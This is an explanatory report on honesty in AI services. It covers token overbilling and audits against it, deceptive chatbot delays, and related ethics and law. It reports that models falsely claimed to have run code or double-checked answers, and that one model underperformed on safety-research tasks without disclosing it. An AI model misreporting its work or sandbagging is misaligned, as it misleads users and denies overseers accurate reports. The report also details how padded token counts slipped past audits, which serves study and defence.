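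Suppose a model writes 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens for an answer and the provider bills for 3,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the customer pays 3 cents for the reasoning instead of 2. Few people would notice the extra cent, but on a million such answers a day the provider would collect an extra $10,000. The bill is a false report of work because no model wrote the additional 1,000 tokens. These token counts are realistic. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a call to an OpenAI model that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

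Competition could make the problem worse. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that a dishonest provider can advertise a lower price per token and make up the difference by overstating the number of tokens used. In the example, it could advertise $6.67 per million tokens, bill for 3,000 tokens and collect the same 2 cents as an honest competitor. Customers who compare price lists would choose the dishonest provider.

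Customers can't verify the token count from the text either, because a model can split the same text into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider bills for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers publish the probability of each token, which would expose unlikely splits. They proved that finding the longest split that would still look plausible is computationally hard in general. But a simple shortcut let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2% on a small Llama model under the loosest sampling setting, and by up to 0.28% under a stricter one.

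They recommend charging by the character instead. "Damascus" has eight letters however the model splits it, so the provider gains nothing by misreporting the split. But providers' costs depend on tokens, so they would earn more on some words than on others. Charging by the character also does little for hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see and a provider would still earn more if its model wrote more.

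### Audits of hidden reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit for reasoning that the provider wants to keep secret. The provider divides the trace into blocks and uses software chosen by the auditor to turn each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines these embeddings into a single short code and gives it to the auditor. Changing any token afterwards would change the code, so the provider is committed to one trace of a fixed length.

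The auditor requests a sample of the embeddings and checks that they match the code. By default, an audit starts with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. Two small neural networks then estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. Checking against the code exposes a provider that simply reports too many tokens, while the relevance test is meant to catch one that fills the trace with junk.

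Sun and colleagues detected more of the inflated traces when a larger share of the tokens was fake. They detected up to 94.7% with three fake tokens for every real one, but about 40% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. At about the level in the earlier example, one fake token for every two real ones, the audit caught nearly all traces padded with random tokens but was less effective against fake tokens taken from real reasoning.

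The network that compares blocks with the answer also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine samples. A language model then reviewed the genuine blocks that had failed and rejected 36.7% of them too. Sun and colleagues suggest that some real reasoning has little to do with the answer, which fits the evidence on redundant reasoning. A relevance test therefore can't reliably distinguish a fraudulent provider from an honest one whose model produces irrelevant reasoning.

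Other audits require less from the provider. PALACE, the system in *Predictive Auditing*, uses the prompt and the answer to estimate how long the hidden reasoning should have been, then compares that estimate with the billed token count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for a trusted auditor who has access to the model. The test needed about 70 queries to flag a provider that misreported its tokens.

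Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, then tested all three audits against a provider that was trying to pass them.

| Audit | What it checks | Average inflation that passed | What a $100 bill could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether hidden blocks seem relevant | 1,469% | $1,569 |
| PALACE | Whether the count fits a predicted length | 247% | $347 |
| Statistical test | Whether counts for visible text fit the model over many requests | 51% | $151 |

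All three audits check something related to the token count instead of the computation. A block can be relevant to an answer even if the model never wrote it while producing that answer. The provider also supplies much of the evidence, and a provider that knows how the audit works can test a report privately before submitting it. Hoque and colleagues made this harder by having the auditor choose the relevance test only after the provider had committed to a trace, and the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%.

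These figures come from a simulated provider on public datasets and show the most that a provider determined to cheat might get away with. Audits that such a provider can beat may still deter providers who would cheat carelessly.

### Tying the bill to the computation

A stronger audit would tie the token count to the run that produced the answer. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) notes that a commitment binds the provider to a sequence of tokens but doesn't prove that the provider ran the model faithfully.

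That proof can come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that signs a record of the program it ran. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that can use either this hardware or a cryptographic proof. The customer first signs a set of limits, such as which models the service may use and how much it may spend. Each company that passes the request on signs a record of doing so. The auditor matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one charge, then recalculates the total. This also catches a bill that lists one genuine receipt twice and leaves out another, which checking receipts one at a time could miss.

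With signed receipts, the prototype added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request, which few users would notice. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks. But the guarantee covers only calls that left signed evidence, and the provider must agree to take part.

Closed commercial models make every method of checking claimed work harder, according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a rival method. With trusted hardware, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead, and the current schemes don't work on Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. An outsider could rerun the model and compare the results, but would need the model's weights, the full text and the random seed, and customers of a closed model never have all three. Full cryptographic proofs usually apply to a simplified version of the model's arithmetic, which may give slightly different results from an honest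 provider's real system.

### Whether overcharging has happened

These audits show that a provider could bill for reasoning tokens its models didn't write, and that customers would struggle to notice. None of them shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has done so.

The closest evidence of actual overbilling concerns gateways, companies that resell access to many developers' models through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions through ten gateways. For GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. One charged 7.6% too much, and another charged 62.8% too much, billing $11.09 instead of the expected $6.81. GPT-4o doesn't write a hidden reasoning trace, so these overcharges didn't come from reasoning tokens. The test can't show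 whether they were deliberate.

A bill can also match the reported count and still be surprisingly large. One gateway in the same test reported 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 when Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's own service. The bill agreed exactly with the gateway's count and prices. The gateway may have used a different model or changed the prompts, but checking the arithmetic can't show which.

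Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for providers that secretly make models write longer visible answers. In their experiments, hidden interventions made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. To audit a service, they ask each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so the instruction adds fewer tokens.

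The audit flagged 7 of 15 live services. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove any of them padded answers on purpose. None of the four services that advertised GPT-4o mini was flagged, compared with 7 of the 11 that advertised other models, nearly all of them newer. The newer models may respond less to the extra instruction, though that doesn't easily explain why services that advertised the same model sometimes got different results. But the researchers set the audit's threshold using small open models and tested each service on only 20 pairs of questions.

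### When the count is right but the tokens aren't worth it

A provider can count every token correctly and still charge for work the customer would rather not buy. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider can run its model with little or a lot of computation. The provider charges 25% more than its costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

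| Computation | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Provider's profit | Customer's benefit after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.06 | $1.09 |
| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 |

The provider makes four times as much profit on the high setting, while the customer's benefit falls by half. The customer stays because the only competitor offers a benefit of at most 38 cents. In experiments with open models, the researchers found that such markets were up to 19% inefficient. They propose an auction in which providers bid on both price and expected quality, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the next-best bidder.

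The extra computation here raises accuracy by 20 points, and a customer who valued each point at 10 cents would want the high setting. A token count alone therefore can't show whether the tokens were worth buying, even if they all improved the answer. The count is even less informative when some of the reasoning is redundant, because an accurate count includes those tokens too.

Flat monthly subscriptions reverse the incentive. Because each extra token costs the provider money, the provider is tempted to do less work than the customer expects. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) lists both inflated quantity and lower quality as risks of hidden operations. An audit designed to catch extra tokens would miss lower quality.

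### Models that report work they didn't do

A model's statements about its own work are separate from the provider's count of billed tokens. A model can write "I checked this twice" without having checked anything, because it generates that sentence one token at a time, like the rest of its answer. A log can confirm that the model ran a search or a program, but only someone with access to the reasoning trace can look for a check made in the reasoning.

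The claim "I will work on it and return in an hour" is easier to test. A model computes only while software is running it, and in an ordinary chat that stops when the reply ends. Some products can start a background task that would let the model keep this promise, and an investigator can check for one. If there is no such task, the user waits an hour while no work is done, because of the model's statement alone and without any timer or held answer.

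The nonprofit research lab Transluce published an early study of models' false claims about past work, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often falsely claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce also found such claims in other OpenAI reasoning models and, less often, in the company's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

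Developers have since tried training models to admit such things. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for getting a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination (presenting made-up information as fact).

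| What the model did | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed after about one in five answers that had no hallucinations, so a confession is useful evidence of a problem but far from proof. These tests were about false facts, and the model may be better or worse at admitting that it didn't run a check it claimed to have run. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* adds that models won't confess to behavior they don't know is wrong.

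A model's statements can also omit that it is doing less than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks framed as safety research and that its responses did not mention this.

### Models' estimates of their own time

Models also estimate their own working time poorly. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models overestimated the time by a factor of 4 to 7, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Their estimates afterwards could be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction. On longer tasks with several steps, their estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

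The models also struggled to say which of two tasks would take longer. On pairs chosen so that the harder-sounding task was actually quicker, GPT-5 was right 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported p-value of 0.033 matches a one-sided test of 2 correct answers out of 11, so this result may rest on very few pairs.

A model could use the amount of text it has written as a rough clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that tokens come in order, as events do, and that longer texts generally take people longer to communicate. A model that tracked its position in the text might therefore estimate how much it had written, but to convert that to seconds it would also need to know how fast it was running, which changes with the hardware and the load.

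### Why models make these claims

Imitation of human writing is a fairly good explanation for the time estimates models make before a task. Models learn from text in which people describe how long jobs take people, so they predict minutes for work that takes a model seconds. Imitation also explains why GPT-5 did worse than guessing on the misleading pairs. A model that only lacked a clock should get about half of them right, but one that relies on how hard a task sounds will usually pick the wrong task. Promising to return in an hour and claiming to have run code on a laptop are also things a human colleague might write.

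The lack of a clock better explains the estimates made afterwards. If imitation were the only cause, these should also have been mostly too long, but they were wrong in both directions. Missing information may also affect models' claims about earlier steps. Transluce noted that OpenAI's reasoning models couldn't see their reasoning from previous turns of a conversation. A model asked how it had reached an earlier answer therefore had no record of that reasoning and could only write a plausible account.

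Neither explanation accounts for Transluce's finding that reasoning models made more false claims than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because all these models learned from human text. The missing reasoning could explain part of the difference, but not a false claim in a model's first reply. Training is a plausible cause of the rest. Developers reward reasoning models for answers that a grader accepts, and a grader who sees only the answer may prefer one that claims to have been checked. OpenAI notes in its work on confessions that a model can take a shortcut and still produce an answer that looks correct. The high rate of true confessions also suggests that models often have some information about their own errors and leave it out of their answers. To test this explanation, researchers would need to vary only the reward for sounding diligent, which none of these studies did.

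Developers can fix some of these claims without knowing what causes them. If the software gives the model a task's start time and the current time, the model can calculate how long the task took. A claim to have checked something twice needs a log that the user can open, and a promise to return in an hour needs a program that will start the model again.

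## Ethics, law and company rules: when a delay or display deceives

Many misleading displays contain no false statement. A pause has no words, and a timer can be accurate to the second. Whether a pause or timer deceives anyone depends on what people conclude from it and on who wanted them to reach that conclusion.

### Misleading with true words

Suppose a customer asks a mechanic whether the brakes are safe. The mechanic never looked at them, but answers, "I had the car for six hours." The answer is true, but the customer will drive away believing that somebody inspected the brakes.

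The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 how people reach such conclusions. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough. The six hours are relevant to the question only if the mechanic spent some of them on the brakes, so the customer infers that the mechanic did. Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it.

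Philosophers commonly define a lie as stating something one believes to be false in order to make others believe it. By that definition, the mechanic misled the customer without lying. Some philosophers consider misleading someone less bad than lying, because the customer drew the conclusion and could have asked another question. That excuse is weaker for a chatbot's display, because the user can't ask a spinner what it means.

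*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) describes Isaac and Bridewell's account of deception, which covers both lying and misleading. They argue that a statement deceives if it breaks the norms people expect in that conversation and serves an ulterior purpose. A statement can deceive by distracting the listener with an irrelevant truth, or because the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. A program that picks a status word at random fits the second description well, because it never checks the word against the work. But the account also requires an ulterior purpose, and amusing a programmer hardly qualifies as one.

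### Signals of a state the machine lacks

Danaher extends the account from statements to faces, gestures and other signals, and sorts robot deception by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. Superficial state deception occurs when a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Hidden state deception occurs when a robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has, which it could do by turning its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

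Danaher argues that a machine usually doesn't deceive people by signaling an inner state it supposedly lacks. Nobody can observe another person's love directly, so behavior is the best evidence of it. If a robot's behavior fits some state consistently and completely, people are justified in treating the state as real. A signal misleads only when it conflicts with the rest of the robot's behavior, as painted eyes would on a robot that couldn't describe anything in front of it. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviorism, a claim about evidence that leaves open what minds really are.

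On this view, the word "Thinking" isn't false merely because a machine displays it. A reasoning model that tries one approach to a tax question, finds an error and switches to another is doing much of what people call thinking. Even Sherry Turkle, a prominent critic of robots that simulate emotion, accepts that simulated thinking might be real thinking. Her objection to simulated feeling would apply better to the supportive thinking pane in Cox and colleagues' experiment, which displayed a promise of a safe space.

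Danaher's defense doesn't cover an operator holding back a finished answer. It relies on inner states being hidden from everyone, but the operator can check its logs to see whether a server was computing. Typing dots shown after the reply is finished contradict those logs, though the visitor can't see this. The dots also conceal that the reply is ready, so they are partly a case of hidden state deception, which Danaher considers the most serious kind and compares to betrayal. A five-second delay is a much smaller wrong than secret filming, but both conceal what the machine is doing.

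Danaher also recommends asking whose motives a signal serves. For a typing indicator, the answer is normally the company that switched it on or the one that made it the default.

### Deception meant to benefit the user

Designers sometimes argue that a small deception helps everyone. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. (This is Desney Tan of Microsoft Research, not the Tan who led the GPT-4o experiment.)

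Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* gives examples of designs that deceive people. When early electronic telephone exchanges made a switching error, they put the call through to a wrong number, because callers would blame themselves and redial. Signs at amusement parks overestimate the length of the line. Some experimental rehabilitation robots underreport how hard a patient is pushing, so that the patient pushes harder and recovers sooner. Coin-counting machines are rumored to count more slowly than they could, because customers distrust a quick total.

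The closest example to a chatbot's thinking display comes from tax software. According to the University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017), TurboTax used a preset animated progress bar to build confidence in the product by making it look busy with the customer's figures.

The definition covers very different benefits. The rehabilitation patient gets stronger, while the tax customer feels calmer about a return that is as accurate as before. If the software had already checked the return properly, the customer's confidence is justified and the bar only misrepresents how real work was done. If it hadn't, the bar could remove a worry that might have led the customer to find a mistake. A chatbot that pauses for effect carries the same risk, because users who think an answer has had careful attention may check it less.

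Adar and colleagues borrow their framework of motive, means and opportunity from criminology. Tan and colleagues apply it to delays, where the motive might be to help users reflect, the means is control over what the screen shows, and the opportunity exists because users can't verify the processing time. They add that the ethics depend partly on whether a truthful alternative was available. A chatbot nearly always has one, because the screen has room for a sentence explaining the wait.

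### The dispute over added delays

After finding that people rated slower answers as more thoughtful, Tan and colleagues suggested that developers of writing and research tools "might deliberately pace responses, even if the model could respond faster". The software could infer the user's type of task and pace its answers to suit.

Tan and colleagues also warn that novices may trust slow answers too much while experts stay skeptical, and that an artificial wait could do harm in medicine or finance. They place the practice somewhere between deception and positive friction, a small slowdown that encourages people to think. If designers set the pace to influence how people interpret an answer, Tan and colleagues want users to have an explanation of it or control over it. Tan told Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it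 is "could just make it slow".

Elgan (2026), in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, calls the proposal unethical, arguing that the participants believed something untrue and that researchers who discover a false belief should correct it instead of recommending designs that depend on it. Elgan concedes that other software has long used loading animations, and that people-search sites show slow, fake progress bars to make a report seem worth paying for. But many people believe that chatbots, unlike people-search sites, have minds, so a staged pause reinforces a much larger mistake.

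Elgan is somewhat unfair to Tan and colleagues, who call for the openness that Elgan accuses their paper of lacking. But the criticism does expose a tension in their advice. If a pause improves ratings because people take it for deliberation, a label explaining the pause would probably remove that effect. A company that added the pause and disclosed the reason might end up with a slower product without better ratings. Tan and colleagues didn't test a disclosed delay, so this is a prediction.

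In the experiment, each person's delay was the same for every question, important or not, and some people still took it for thinking. This casts doubt on one of Elgan's suggestions, that people might learn AI doesn't think as they do if response times were more random and unrelated to a question's importance.

A pause would improve the reputation of bad quick answers as much as good ones, so it can't be defended as merely correcting an unfair prejudice against speed. People do lose something when they dismiss a good answer because it arrived in two seconds. But if a provider knows that its quick answers are as accurate as its slow ones, it can say so, which corrects the prejudice without making anyone wait an extra 18 seconds.

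Intent also matters less than this argument suggests. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies that steer users toward beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not anyone designed them to. Tan and colleagues credit the paper with identifying "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slow pacing simulates mental effort. Under this definition, an operator who never opened the settings could still be running a dark pattern.

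Users can't be expected to catch such patterns themselves. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. People readily noticed simulated authority and an overconfident tone, but they often missed flattery and wordiness or accepted them as normal chatbot behavior, and a pause is even more ordinary. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, 2026) proposes raising awareness, giving users tools to intervene, and improving regulation or enforcement. Awareness and user tools would probably achieve little against added delays, because even a suspicious user who times the reply can't tell a deliberate delay from a busy server.

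### Pauses that work when users know the reason

Some pauses lose nothing when the operator explains them. Consider two notices that a chatbot could show above a finished answer:

- "Your answer is ready. Write down your own guess first. The answer will appear in 20 seconds."
- "Your answer is ready. We are holding it for 20 seconds so that it seems more carefully considered."

The user of the first chatbot can still guess the answer and may compare that guess with the chatbot's. Park's participants used their waits in much the same way, and became better at telling a good algorithm from a bad one. The second notice defeats the purpose of the pause it describes. An operator unwilling to publish the reason for a delay has good grounds to suspect that the delay deceives users.

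In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six visible obstacles. Twenty-four people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with each of the six modified ones, and without any chatbot. They rated on a five-point scale how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The average with the ordinary chatbot was 2.00.

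| What the user faced | Increase in ownership |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2.71 |
| The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Prompts needed 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Replies were one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Replies stayed visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| The user drafted a response before the chatbot gave one | 1.04 |
| Replies were visible only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 |

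People could see what each obstacle required of them, so these gains didn't depend on a false belief that the chatbot was working harder. Five of the six obstacles also helped people remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, and the version that only asked questions raised it by 0.40.

However, all six obstacles increased workload, and each made the task take longer on average than writing without a chatbot. Writing without a chatbot also produced the highest sense of ownership and the best recall, so someone who wants to feel ownership of a short paragraph and remember it might do better to write it unaided. One person said the only use of the 15-second limit "would be to frustrate", and another padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the required length.

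Drafting a response before seeing the chatbot's, the obstacle most like the first notice above, was the only one that didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then adopted the chatbot's finished text. So an honest pause may not help much. They had considered withholding the reply for a while, but dropped the idea because a long wait "risked feeling punitive". Many participants wanted to switch the obstacles on and off to suit the task. Letting them do so would settle most of the ethical question, since a user who chooses a delay knows that it exists.

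### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of its document, organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that claims to have run a check it never ran isn't being truthful about what it does.

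OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (October 2025) also told models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to an older one in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This includes white lies and false impressions deliberately created with technically true statements, so the mechanic's answer about the six hours would break this standard. The document also says that Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, and that it is dishonest to deliver a deliberately weakened result while pretending otherwise.

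Under the constitution, Claude's reasoning before an answer can be exploratory, but it should reflect the true reasoning behind what Claude does. This standard is demanding because, in experiments, some models' reasoning traces left out factors that had influenced their answers. A model could fail to meet it without trying to deceive.

Statements that nobody takes as sincere are an exception. Anthropic calls them performative assertions, and Mowshowitz gives the examples of playing devil's advocate or another character in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. "Caffeinating..." above a progress symbol is a similar kind of statement.

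Both documents cover the conduct of a model, but ordinary software draws the timer, the typing dots and the status words, and the model usually can't see them. ChatLab's typing delay, for example, starts only after the model has finished. A company could therefore train an honest model and put a misleading display on top of it without breaking any rule about how the model should behave.

### Consumer law

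Consumer law applies to the company, so it can cover the display as well as the model's words. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company's practice is deceptive if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. Implied claims count, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

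In 1959, Colgate-Palmolive ran a television advertisement in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper clean after a coat of the company's shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was sand on plexiglass. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that the hidden substitution was deceptive in itself, even if the cream could do what the advertisement claimed, because viewers thought they were seeing the proof with their own eyes. Similarly, an animated search that plays after the real search has finished can lead users to believe they are watching the real one.

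The FTC has also acted against companies over a computer scan whose results didn't come from scanning. In 2019, Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, agreed to pay $35 million over a program that supposedly looked for signs of malicious software. According to the FTC, the result depended entirely on whether customers had ticked any of four boxes about their computer's symptoms before the scan began. Customers then paid for repairs based on this false report of work.

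A chatbot's delay would be a harder case. Many reasonable people know that a bot isn't typing, and a status display often appears after the customer has paid. To show that the display was material, the FTC would need evidence that it affects choices such as whether to subscribe. In the travel site experiment, showing a search changed which site people chose, which is roughly the right kind of evidence, though for a different product. Under the policy statement, the FTC can also infer that an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it, so a company's explanation of why it added typing dots could be used as evidence against it.

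European Union law is closer to Grice's view, because under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 a practice can be misleading through its overall presentation even when every fact in it is correct. The practice must be likely to deceive the average consumer about something such as a product's main characteristics, and likely to cause a decision the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made. In its guidance, the European Commission counts continuing to use an online service as such a decision, so the directive could apply to free chatbots too.

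The EU's AI Act adds a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This would help a visitor who thinks typing dots mean a person is typing, but not one who knows they are talking to a bot and wrongly thinks it is still working. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would seldom cover a wait of a few seconds, but it might cover a staged pause that persuaded someone to trust dangerous medical advice.

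No regulator or court appears to have applied any of these rules to a deliberately delayed chatbot answer. That isn't very surprising, since each user loses only a few seconds and the proof is in the operator's logs.

### One test for five displays

Two questions cover most of the philosophers' criteria and the legal rules: does the display lead an ordinary user to believe something false about the work, and would it still serve its purpose if the user knew the truth? A display is deceptive if it creates a false belief and depends on that belief to serve its purpose. If it creates a false belief but would serve its purpose without it, the wording should be improved.

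| Display | What a user may believe | Verdict | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner while the servers are busy | The answer isn't ready | Honest | "Waiting for a free server. Work on your question hasn't started." |
| Typing dots over a finished reply | Someone or something is still writing | Deceptive if the aim is to look human or careful | "Your reply is ready. Showing it one part at a time. Show all now?" |
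| Random status word | Depends on the word | Honest if absurd, misleading if plausible | "Still working" |
| Accurate timer over redundant reasoning | All the time improved the answer | Needs better wording | "Worked for 60 seconds. Longer work doesn't always mean a better answer." |
| "I checked this twice", with no check | Two checks took place | False | "I haven't checked this." |

An idle delay isn't dishonest in itself. While a request waits in a queue, no machine is working on the answer, but a plain spinner doesn't imply that one is, and the user would be just as willing to wait after learning about the queue. Adding the word "Thinking" would make the display dishonest, because the model hasn't started.

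Whether typing dots deceive depends on their purpose. ChatBot.com's reason for its delays, giving people time to read one message before the next arrives, would still hold if users were told about them. An operator who wants visitors to imagine a person typing, or a machine taking care, relies on their not knowing that the delay is artificial. A button that shows the whole reply at once is a fairly good test of motive, since an operator who only wants to give people time to read would lose nothing by offering it.

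A random status phrase is a problem only when it names something the program could be doing, such as "Checking sources". A developer who wants to name steps should connect each phrase to the event it describes, so that "Searching" appears when the program sends a search request and disappears when the results come back.

The timer is the hardest of the five to judge. Every second it shows is real, and the company isn't hiding anything, because it can't know during the wait which reasoning will prove redundant. The timer also remains useful to users who know this, because it shows that the program hasn't frozen. Users are misled when they take a longer time as a sign of a better answer. A company that advertises long thinking times as proof of better answers makes that inference for them, and an accurate number then misleads in the same way as the mechanic's six hours. If the timer also counts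 time in a queue, an honest display would show the two separately, as in "12 seconds waiting, 48 seconds working".

The invented double-check fails regardless of intent, because it is an explicit false claim that people may rely on when deciding whether to check a figure themselves. It is also the only display that a designer can't simply reword, because the model writes a new sentence each time. The software can still use the record of what ran to print its own line under the answer, such as "Calculations run: 0. Sources opened: 0."
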